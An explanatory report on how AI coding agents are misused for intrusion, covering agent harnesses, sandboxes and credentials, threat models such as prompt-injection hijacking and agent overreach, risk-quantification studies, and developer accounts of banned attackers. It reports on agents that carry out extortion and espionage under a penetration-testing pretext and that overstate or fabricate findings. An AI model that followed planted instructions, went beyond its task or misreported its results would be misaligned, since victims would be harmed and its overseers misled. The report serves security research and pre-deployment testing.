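# Misuse of AI coding agents for intrusion, and the case for testing them before release

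## Coding agents, their credentials and the stages of an intrusion

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read files, write code and execute commands. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write software, find faults and operate the systems it runs on. The agents work on real machines, often with the passwords and keys of the person or company they work for. The same abilities can be used for intrusion, which means entering a computer system and acting within it without the owner's permission. An attack can come from the agent's own user, who orders it, or from an outsider who tricks the agent into it. Some AI developers and public institutes therefore do pre-deployment testing, which measures how much of an attack a model can carry out, and how readily it goes along with one, before the model is released.

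### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program called a harness turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a final message, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single request.

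The model acts on the machine only by writing commands for the program to run, so the program is the natural place to check them. The output of each command comes back as text in the same stream as the user's instructions. Labels mark where each piece of text came from, but one model reads all of it. This allows prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction.

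The most powerful tool on the list is usually the shell, the program through which people operate a computer by typing commands. An agent with shell access can run any command that the user's account is allowed to run. For a programmer's account, that includes reading nearly all of the user's files, installing software, connecting to other machines and deleting files. The agent does not need a separate tool for each job, because it can run the programs already on the machine and write a new one when none fits.

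Approval prompts are the oldest limit on this. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, Claude Code could read by default and run a few harmless commands freely, but the user had to approve nearly everything else. Users approved roughly 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, but Anthropic also found that users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

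An allow-list spares the user some of these decisions by naming in advance the commands or internet addresses that need no approval. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a policy for the company's own staff, under which Codex may reach expected addresses, cannot reach certain others, and must ask about unfamiliar ones. A second agent answers some of these requests in the user's place.

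A sandbox goes further, because the operating system enforces a boundary around the agent's commands whatever the model outputs. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* says that, by default, commands from Claude Code can write only in the working folder and reach only approved internet domains, though they can read almost the entire computer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex on a programmer's machine starts with network access off and writing limited to the current workspace. Neither boundary is complete. Codex's sandbox covers its own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and then by default runs the commands without one. Users can also choose to run Codex with no sandbox and no approvals, though OpenAI advises against it.

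### Keys, tokens and permissions

The permission to read almost everything matters because the files on the disk can include credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may act there. Keys and tokens are strings of characters that programs present to one another, much as a person types a password. The receiving system checks the string but generally cannot detect whether it was stolen, so a stolen key can work as well for the thief as for the owner.

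On a programmer's machine, these strings sit in predictable places. According to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and storage over the internet, its command-line tool accepts keys from environment variables (named values that the system passes to each program it starts) or from configuration files. The tool saves what the user enters in two local files. Any program running under the user's account, including commands run by an agent, can normally read them. To limit this access, OpenAI offers a setting that makes chosen files unreadable to Codex, and its staff keep Codex's login credentials in the operating system's protected store.

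GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through the supply chain of shared software. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 compromised machines, or about nine per secret on average. That is a striking amount of duplication, although victims of one attack are not a random sample of programmers' machines. Secrets also leak through published code. GitGuardian counted about 28.65 million leaked secrets in 2025 in public code on GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, up from about 21 million the year before, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*.

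Automated build systems hold credentials too. Such a system takes each change to the code, tests it and installs the new version on the company's servers, and for the last step it has to authenticate with the cloud provider. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes the usual arrangement, in which the company creates a credential with the provider and stores a copy at GitHub, and the build system presents that copy on every run. The copy works until somebody replaces it. Alternatively, the build job can identify itself to the provider when it starts and receive a short-lived token that works only for that job and then expires. A thief who finds the token a day later cannot use it, but someone who controls the job while it runs, or an agent working inside it, still can.

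The permissions behind a credential determine what someone can do with it. A cloud provider ties each credential to an identity, which may be a person's account or a role (a set of permissions that people and programs take on temporarily). In AWS's terms, policies determine which actions the identity may perform, on which resources and under what conditions. One key may let its holder read the files in a single storage folder, while another may let them delete the whole company's data.

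Least privilege means giving an identity only the permissions its task requires. AWS's *Security best practices in IAM* recommends it, along with temporary credentials in place of permanent keys, and warns that AWS's ready-made policies may be too broad for a given customer. It also allows teams to start with broad permissions and trim them as they learn what the work needs, but trimming takes effort and is easy to put off.

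It is also hard to know which permissions there are to trim. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that access in a cloud account is the union of permissions attached to identities and permissions attached to resources, modified by conditions, and that no single list contains the result. Somebody has to compute it, in accounts that may hold thousands of storage areas and tens of thousands of roles. A programmer who gives an agent a credential may therefore not know everything the agent can access with it.

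### Why ordinary work needs this access

Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its website, which fails to start. A programmer asks an agent to find the cause and fix it. The agent first reads the build system's log, for which it needs a token. The build succeeded, so the fault must lie in a later step. The agent checks the cluster, the group of servers that run the site, for the state of the failed programs and their last messages, and learns that the database rejected their password. It compares the site's settings with the company's store of secrets and finds that a colleague changed the password last week, but the settings still point to the old entry. It corrects the reference, saves the change to the shared code, starts a new deployment and watches the site start.

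In perhaps a dozen ordinary commands, the agent has used credentials for the build system, the cluster, the secrets store and the code, and has changed what customers see.

A careful company could withhold part of that access. OpenAI's rules for its own staff let Codex inspect a cluster's state and logs "for debugging" without asking, and they can block specific commands that the company considers dangerous or hold them for approval. When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, the service removes configured secrets before the agent starts work. An agent under such limits could still have diagnosed the shop's fault, and a person could have applied the fix. But every restriction leaves people with some of the work that the agent was supposed to save them, and Anthropic, at least, has moved towards giving more access. It says that twelve months earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving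 Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages, which the table lists in textbook order. Real intruders skip stages, go back to earlier ones and often fail halfway. The right-hand column gives a counterpart from lawful work for each stage.

| Stage | What an intruder does | Similar work with permission |
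|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Finds out which machines, services and staff an organisation has, and what software it runs | An administrator lists everything the company exposes to the internet |
| Entry | Gains a first foothold through a software flaw, a deceptive message or a leaked password | A hired tester tries the same routes under contract |
| Gathering credentials | Searches the machine for passwords, keys and tokens | A security team looks for stray secrets in order to cancel them |
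| Raising privileges | Turns an ordinary account into one with an administrator's powers | An auditor checks which accounts could acquire powers they should not have |
| Lateral movement | Goes from one compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation | An engineer logs in to a second server to trace a fault |
| Taking data | Copies files to a place outside the organisation | A backup job copies the database to another provider |
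| Extortion | Demands money to unlock files or to keep stolen ones private | None |

An intruder who gets control of the laptop in the example above also finds tokens for the build system, the cluster and the store of secrets, and may not need to break into anything else. The intruder's later logins look much like the programmer's own.

Investigators make finer distinctions using ATT&CK, a public catalogue compiled from observed attacks. It is maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The catalogue separates tactics, the attacker's purpose at a given moment, from techniques, the means of achieving it. Lateral movement, for example, is a tactic that can be achieved through several techniques. Each technique has a number, so investigators can describe different attacks in the same terms, and studies of AI misuse use these numbers to count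 what an agent did or helped with. The counts can mislead, because one technique may take a single command while another takes a month of skilled work, and a long list of techniques is weak evidence that the attack succeeded.

### Authorisation

Few of the actions in the table are criminal in themselves. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it, and administrators search for passwords and trace access from machine to machine as part of their job. They differ from criminals in having authorisation, which is the consent of the system's owner. For a hired test, authorisation is normally a written agreement that names the systems in scope, the dates and the permitted methods.

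Goldberg and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex read-only credentials to a company's live AWS environment and asked them 28 questions, including which identities would give the widest reach if compromised, which secrets a compromised program would expose, and which attack paths led to the most privileged roles. A defender asks these questions to decide what to repair first, but an intruder with a stolen key would ask them in almost the same words.

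The agents' answers were incomplete. The researchers pooled the validated findings of three systems and weighted them by importance. Claude Code found 34% of the pool, Codex 28%, and a product made by the researchers' employer, Sola Security, 55%. The company has an obvious interest in that ranking. On one question, Claude Code looked at 40 of roughly 5,000 storage areas and reported that none had an access policy, though 65 had policies granting read access to any identity. Such an answer could falsely reassure a defender. Missed findings matter much less to an intruder, who needs only one open path, so a completeness score probably understates how useful such an agent is to an attacker.

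A command looks the same whether or not the system's owner has authorised it. The agent has only the text and the user's stated purpose to go on, and a criminal can claim to have the owner's permission as easily as a tester can. A false claim of this kind is called a pretext. Refusing all security work would protect an agent against pretexts but make it useless to the people who defend systems.

Studies of misuse measure three things that are easy to confuse: capability, willingness and uplift. Capability is how much of an attack an agent can carry out when it tries, which researchers often measure on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. Willingness is how often an agent agrees to carry out an attack when asked. An agent may be very capable but refuse nearly every such request, or agree to all of them but be too weak to succeed. Uplift is how much more an attacker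 achieves with the agent than without it. It depends on the attacker's skill as well as the agent's capability. An agent that maps a network perfectly adds little for an expert who already has a tool that does so, but may add a good deal for a beginner.

A safeguard is any measure by the developer that stops misuse, such as training the model to refuse, running a classifier (a second model that screens requests and blocks some), checking who holds an account, or banning the holder. Approval prompts and sandboxes instead protect the user's machine and data from the agent's mistakes and from outsiders. They do little to protect a third party whom the user has decided to attack, because a user who controls the settings can switch them off.

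## Threat models: who directs the agent, and what an attack requires

A threat model describes a possible attack by stating who the attacker is, what access they start with, what they want and whom they harm. It is mainly used to choose defences, because a measure that stops one attacker may not stop another. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, advises in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a threat model should also state its assumptions, such as the tools, skills and resources the attack needs. For coding agents, which defence to choose depends mostly on who directs the agent.

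| Threat model | Who directs the agent | Access at the start | Goal | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed misuse | The agent's own paying user | An account with the AI developer, but no access to the target | Money, secrets or disruption | An organisation with no connection to the agent |
| Hijacking | An outsider who plants text where the agent will read it | Only the ability to publish or send something | The user's credentials, or a foothold at the user's employer | The user and the employer, then perhaps their customers |
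| Stolen agent or stolen AI key | A thief | A machine with an agent already logged in, or a copied key to a model | More access from that machine, or free use of the model in another's name | The owner, and anyone the thief attacks next |
| Overreach | Nobody orders the attack; a user has set some other task | Whatever the user gave the agent for the task | Completion of the task | The owner of a system outside the task |

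### Which safeguards fit which attacker

In directed misuse, the user does not want to restrain the agent, so defence falls to the developer and the victim. The developer can train the model to refuse, which works best when a request is openly criminal but does little when it looks like routine work, as most stages of an intrusion can. A user who asks for one step at a time may never make a request that deserves refusal on its own. Monitoring an account over days is more likely to detect the misuse, because the sequence of requests can reveal a purpose that is not apparent from any single one.

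None of this applies to a user who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own hardware. Such a user can retrain the model and remove its safety layers, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

In a hijacking the user is honest, so account checks find nothing and a ban would punish the victim. Refusal training may not help much either, because the attacker can plant instructions for something that is harmless in itself and that programmers routinely request, such as reading a settings file and sending its contents to a web address. Developers can train models to ignore instructions that arrive inside files and web pages. If a model follows them anyway, the damage depends on what the agent can reach, so sandboxes, lists of permitted addresses and narrow credentials still protect the user.

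A thief with a stolen key to an AI service is in much the same position as an attacker who pays for an account, except that the account is in someone else's name. Refusals and classifiers still apply, but identity checks fail because the developer verified the key's owner. Once somebody notices the theft, cancelling the key ends the thief's access. A thief who controls a machine with an agent on it can do far more, because the agent already has tools and credentials there and its requests come from the expected computer. That thief can also loosen any setting that the user could. The useful defences are those that work against any intruder, such as few standing permissions, short-lived tokens and monitoring for unusual logins.

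When an agent overreaches, there is no harmful request to refuse and no suspicious account to ban. Training may make overreach rarer, but isolation enforced by the operating system or the network, together with monitoring of the agent's commands, is a firmer safeguard. The isolation has to hold against an agent that may be good at finding flaws in software, including the software that confines it.

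### Which stages cost the attacker most

Besides matching safeguards to attackers, a developer needs to decide which new abilities in a model should cause concern. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that the main danger is a sharp drop in the time and rare skill needed for some stages of an attack. Finding a flaw unknown to the software's maker, for example, can take an expert months, which has mostly limited attacks that use such flaws to well-funded groups.

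The researchers propose re-pricing the stages of a basket of typical attacks as models improve, much as a statistics office measures inflation by pricing the same basket of goods every year. They chose seven kinds of attack, including phishing and malware, after studying more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. For each kind, they look for the stages that are bottlenecks, test models on those stages, and combine the results into a score for how far a model lowers the attacker's costs.

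A bottleneck here is any stage that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. To find bottlenecks, ten offensive security experts at Google estimated the resources needed to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. They assumed a Google security expert of median skill did the work without AI. The researchers then converted working days into dollars, using a salary of $500,000.

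| Stage | Cases in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malicious code | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Acting on the goal, such as taking or destroying data | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the attack to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling compromised machines from outside | 3 | 6% |
| Installing lasting access | 2 | 3% |

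These shares limit how much AI can reduce the cost of an attack. If AI made preparation free, an average attack would still cost about two thirds as much as before, and free installation would save only 3%. The ranking of stages also changes as some become cheaper. If preparation were free, reconnaissance would make up about 30% of the remaining cost.

The dollar amounts are less reliable than the ranking. Acting on the goal cost an average of $525,000 with SolarWinds included and $16,500 without it. States carried out several of the thirteen attacks, whereas an ordinary criminal may buy ready-made malware and skip the most expensive stage.

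A few developers have put costs of this kind into their safety policies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the example of Magic, an AI company whose cyber threshold is a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks. In 2023, an early version of OpenAI's policy proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important tasks. OpenAI later removed that measure, and its reason for doing so is not known.

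### From cheaper attacks to expected damage

A cheaper attack adds harm only if more people try it, more attempts succeed or each success does more damage. SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, has built models that estimate these quantities separately. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present nine of them, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. All nine use the same product:

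expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers calculate the probability of success by dividing the attack into MITRE's tactics and multiplying the chances of getting through each one, given success in the one before. Small gains at each stage therefore compound. In a hypothetical attack with eight stages, raising the chance of success at each stage from 80% to 90% raises the overall chance from about 17% to about 43%.

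The researchers first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty on one of two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws). Because no data link such scores to crime, they relied on expert judgement. Nine of the 43 security specialists they approached gave a best guess and a range for each factor, discussed their disagreements and then answered again. A Monte Carlo simulation turned the answers into a spread of possible losses by repeatedly drawing random values from those ranges and multiplying them.

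SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* reports that specialists covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies by a mid-level criminal group, and that this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imagined experts.

The AI systems of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained the increase. Estimated losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to answers in which AI tools hindered the attackers, and partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so excluded the most expensive outcomes. Any part of the fall that comes from the narrower ranges is an artefact of the estimation method.

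Human experts expected much larger increases than simulated experts in the one scenario that both estimated, sometimes more than ten times as large, so the totals for the other scenarios may be too low. The models also assume that attackers get past every safeguard and that defences don't change. SaferAI had not yet checked the models against real incidents, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

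Anterola and colleagues adapted the method in July 2026 to estimate, in dollars, how much cybercrime damage a newer model would add. For each kind of attack, they estimate the damage with AI, subtract the damage without it, and scale the result by how widely the developer releases the model. Their baseline for all cybercrime, about $500 billion a year with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, comes from *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* by GovAI, an AI policy research institute. With these inputs, they estimate that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026 would add about $67.9 billion a year, or roughly 14% of the baseline, if anyone could buy access to it.

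That figure is much less exact than it looks, because the researchers provisionally guessed the division of the baseline among attacks, the added success and the effect of release conditions. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. If better defences halved the added damage from low-skill attacks, the total would be $43.1 billion. Anterola and colleagues strongly claim only that unrestricted sale would add more than $1 billion a year in damage. That conclusion holds across the whole range of the baseline, but it still depends on their other guesses.

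Yearly averages can also hide rare disasters. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026, covers programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and destroy data. It estimates that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite-quality exploits, the added damage would plausibly be billions of dollars a year. GovAI also asked security experts and forecasters how likely it was that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that this capability was widely available. GovAI ran this pilot survey in 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos, so the respondents had not seen what that model could do.

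### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 200 attackers use a coding agent in one year and each picks 10 targets. The agent accepts 90% of the attacks and can complete 20% of those it accepts. The developer or the victim stops half of these in time.

200 × 10 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 180 breaches

Halving any one factor leaves 90 breaches, but some factors are much harder to halve than others. Bans or arrests would have to remove 100 attackers, or each attacker would have to be limited to five targets. To halve acceptance, the agent would have to refuse 55% of attacks instead of 10%. Defenders would have to stop 75% of the remaining attacks instead of 50%. The completion rate may be the hardest to halve, since completing an attack takes many of the same skills that programmers pay for.

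In this example, a more capable model would be a much bigger threat than a more compliant one. If the agent accepted every attack, the total would rise only to 200, but if it completed every attack it accepted, the total would rise to 900.

The uplift is the 180 breaches minus the number the same people would have managed with older tools. If they would have managed 30, the uplift is 150. Real values for such a calculation are hard to find. Even for AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, no public source has complete counts, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Multiplying factors also gives zero whenever any one of them is zero, which is why Anthropic adds the components of its risk score for banned accounts, as Guru, Moix and Klein explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

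A more serious problem is that the multiplication treats the factors as independent. Suppose that 100 of the attackers are skilled and 100 are unskilled. The agent accepts all of the skilled attackers' attacks and completes 35% of them, and 80% of the completed attacks go unstopped. It accepts 80% of the unskilled attackers' attacks and completes 5% of those, and 20% of the completed attacks go unstopped. The averages are still 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, but the skilled attackers cause 280 breaches and the unskilled ones 8, for a total of 288. Removing half the attackers could therefore leave anywhere from 8 to 280 breaches, depending on which ones are removed.

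The factors also affect one another over time. If attacks succeed more often, they become more profitable and attract more attackers, until victims respond to their losses by spending more on defence. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* raised both effects and suggested asking experts directly about total damage, so that their estimates could account for them. SaferAI accepted that treating the factors as independent was a limiting assumption, but replied that narrow questions at least ensure the experts all have the same attack in mind, and that estimating each factor separately shows where the risk comes from. It had not tested which approach predicts better.

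### What a test has to measure

It makes sense to test an agent's capability and willingness separately. Capability tests should be run with refusals switched off as far as possible, because otherwise a low score could mean either that the agent couldn't carry out the attack or that it refused to. Willingness tests should include requests with and without a pretext, and count agreement even where the attack would have failed.

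Testers also need to run whole attacks with the safeguards on, because separate averages don't show how refusals are distributed. Suppose an agent refuses one request in ten and an intrusion takes twenty requests. If refusals are random, only about 12% of intrusions will finish without one. If the agent refuses only openly criminal requests, an attacker who avoids those will never be refused. An attacker who is refused can also ask again, which a test with one attempt per request would miss.

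All of these tests need real tools, because a model may decline to describe an attack in a chat but still carry it out command by command, or describe it fluently but get stuck when a command returns an error. The tasks also need to be long, because a short test can miss what a patient attacker would achieve. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed 30 commands per challenge, and found that small errors in commands did particular harm in tasks with many steps. Anterola and colleagues point to later results from a simulated company network, where success kept rising, without levelling off, as testers let agents process up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

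One successful run is also weak evidence. Two successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%, so Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the number of runs in advance.

Tests for hijacking and overreach need different set-ups, because the user asks for nothing harmful. In both, testers give the agent an honest task. To test for hijacking, they plant text in the material the agent will read. To test for overreach, they leave other systems within reach and record whether the agent attacks them. The theft of an AI key is harder to cover by testing the model, because much depends on whether the developer notices that someone new is using an account.

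### Novices and skilled groups

A novice and a skilled group may gain different things from the same agent. The agent can give a novice the knowledge they lack, including what to do when a step fails, but the novice may not notice when the agent is wrong. A skilled group mostly saves time and can attack more targets at once. It can also correct the agent's mistakes, so it may get more out of a weak agent than a novice would. That advantage should shrink as agents become able to finish an attack unaided.

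Whether novices or skilled groups gain more from an agent depends on the measure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 10% and a skilled group's from 40% to 60%. The novice's chance grows tenfold and the group's only by half, but the group gains more percentage points. If 1,000 novices and 20 groups each attack once, the novices cause 90 extra breaches and the groups 4. For the groups to add as much total damage, each of their extra breaches would have to do 22.5 times as much damage as a novice's, on average.

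The quantitative models do not settle whether AI helps weaker or stronger attackers more. Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency either way. They also compared small and large targets to see whether AI lets attackers move up to better-defended victims, and found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed results for critical infrastructure. Anterola and colleagues attribute 73% of the added damage in their model to low-skill attacks, but they say these attacks dominate because of how they built the model. In GovAI's worm scenario, moderately skilled attackers reach elite level, and a single success could do more damage than a great many small frauds.

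More direct evidence would come from controlled trials in which novices and experts attempt the same intrusion on a cyber range, some with an agent and some without. Murray and colleagues would prefer such trials to expert guesses, but note that they are expensive and can only measure existing systems. Such trials may be impossible for the most capable attackers, since nobody can run a realistic trial of a leading intelligence agency spying on its real targets.

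## What AI developers report about accounts they banned

When an attacker uses a coding agent built on a commercial model, the attacker's instructions and the output of each command pass through the AI developer's servers, so the developer can sometimes observe the attack. Since February 2024, OpenAI has published accounts of the misuse it finds. Anthropic has published the most about misuse of coding agents.

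### What a developer can and cannot see

Anthropic finds offending accounts with classifiers and through its threat intelligence team, whose investigators work out what an account's holder was trying to do. Outside information also helps. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), from OpenAI, includes a case in which investigators tied ChatGPT accounts to hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. The email address used to register one account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Volexity separately concluded that one of these groups used language models, partly because of its pace and its nonsensical decisions, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Few of the cases below have evidence from both the developer and an outside source.

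A developer can see only what happens on its own service. It cannot inspect the victim's computers, so when an agent writes that it has stolen a working password, investigators may need the victim to confirm it. It also cannot see what the attacker does with other tools or another company's model. OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine phishing tools meant to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI also confirmed that one attacker it had stopped was the same one Anthropic had recently described, so each company probably saw only part of that attacker's activity.

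A developer also cannot count the users it fails to detect, who may include the most careful attackers. Records of banned accounts can therefore show that a kind of attack happens, but they cannot reliably show how common it is.

### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic calls this attacker GTG-2002 (GTG, or "generative threat group", is its label for people who misuse AI). The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services.

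The criminal kept standing instructions in a file that Claude Code reads as it works. The file listed preferred methods and included a cover story that the user was testing networks under official support contracts. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected credentials inside networks and disguised attack tools so that antivirus software would miss them. It also analysed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 and were occasionally higher.

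Refusal training should have worked best on requests for ransom notes, which are about as openly criminal as a request can be, but by Anthropic's account it failed there too. Anthropic illustrated the case with simulated files and notes instead of the originals, and it gave no figure for what the victims paid. It banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this type of activity and passed technical details to partners.

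### GTG-1002: an espionage campaign run largely by agents

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

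The attackers had built a framework that split each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude Code. Each task looked legitimate on its own. They also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were testing defences. Splitting up the work made this story harder to check, since a model given only one small task has little to compare the story against.

| Stage | What the agents did | What the human operators did |
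|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked each organisation |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
| Entry | Found flaws, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the move from looking to breaking in |
| Credentials and lateral movement | Collected credentials and tried them on other systems | Approved their use, and access to especially sensitive systems |
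| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |

Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the volume and speed of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, faster than a person can type. In one example break-in, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

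The estimate leaves out a good deal of human work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. That roughly fits the estimate, because someone doing only 10% to 20% of the work on each operation could in principle run five to ten times as many.

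The gain was probably smaller in practice, because the operators had to check the results. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic regards such errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Their most practical complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses the attackers used or digital fingerprints of their files. Investigators of an intrusion usually publish these traces. The computer scientist Toby Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that other organisations can search their own systems for the traces and learn whether the same attackers reached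 them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with companies and laboratories that had agreements with it. That may have helped those partners, but nobody else could check the account.

The attribution to China was equally hard to check. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security, and the attackers' working pattern, which followed office hours with weekends and a Chinese holiday off. He said he could not disclose everything. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely monitored American model over a private one, and suggested that the attackers may have wanted to be seen.

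Other critics doubted that anything new had happened. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, pointed out that the attackers' tools were standard ones that defenders could already detect. Anthropic had said much the same about the tools, but claimed it was new for an agent to choose and operate them. That claim is harder for outsiders to assess. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, praised the disclosure but wrote that nobody could tell which tasks AI had sped up.

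In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler asked why attackers should get such good results when everyone else was struggling with refusals and invented answers. His objection was reasonable in 2025, but later experience has weakened it. In July 2026, security researchers from the start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI's internal code under its bug bounty programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. Claude Opus 5 wrote the exploit for the first flaw after an earlier model had failed. The researchers had an authorised version with fewer restrictions and carried out most of the remaining steps themselves. The case shows that lawful users can now get serious offensive work out of these models, but it is weak evidence of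 what GTG-1002 got out of an older one.

Critics also emphasised the low success rate, which SC Media put at roughly 10% to 17%. That rate is hard to judge without knowing how often human teams succeed against similar targets. An attacker who can try 30 organisations with little effort may also be satisfied with breaching a few of them.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic gains from a reputation for powerful models, and its report urged companies to use AI for defence. But Meta had its own interest in open models, and a company that only wanted to advertise would hardly stress that its product had helped spies and misreported the results to them. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to want outside evidence, which is also the point of the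 objection about indicators.

Little outside evidence on GTG-1002 has appeared. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue now has an entry for the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, but its list of techniques rests on Anthropic's own account, so it isn't independent confirmation. Anthropic has since changed its practice, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators for several newer operations. Logs that investigators have recovered from other attackers' servers are a further check on the general claim that agents can do such work, because no AI developer chose what they contain.

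### A year of banned accounts

Famous cases are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. The best source is the June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues at Anthropic, who examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, they summarised what the user had done and matched it to techniques in ATT&CK. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 ATT&CK tactics.

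Of the 832 users, 80% misused Claude Code. Many of them used it to write malicious software, as a programmer would use it to write any other software, so 80% isn't the share who had an agent break into something.

| What the user got help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing tools for attacks, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
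| Collecting data from a machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Only 54 users had the model help with lateral movement. Manipulation of cloud systems was also rarer than its role in real attacks would suggest. Perhaps the models were not yet good at this work, or the attackers preferred other tools. Bans may also have ended some operations before they got that far, and a developer that intervenes early will always see more preparation than intrusion.

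Guru and colleagues ranked the accounts by giving each a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three components: how threatening the user is, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that each component runs from 0 to 10. A user with clear criminal intent (8) gets the model to build highly effective malware (9), but investigators find no victim (0). The sum is 17 out of 30, whereas multiplying the components would give 0.

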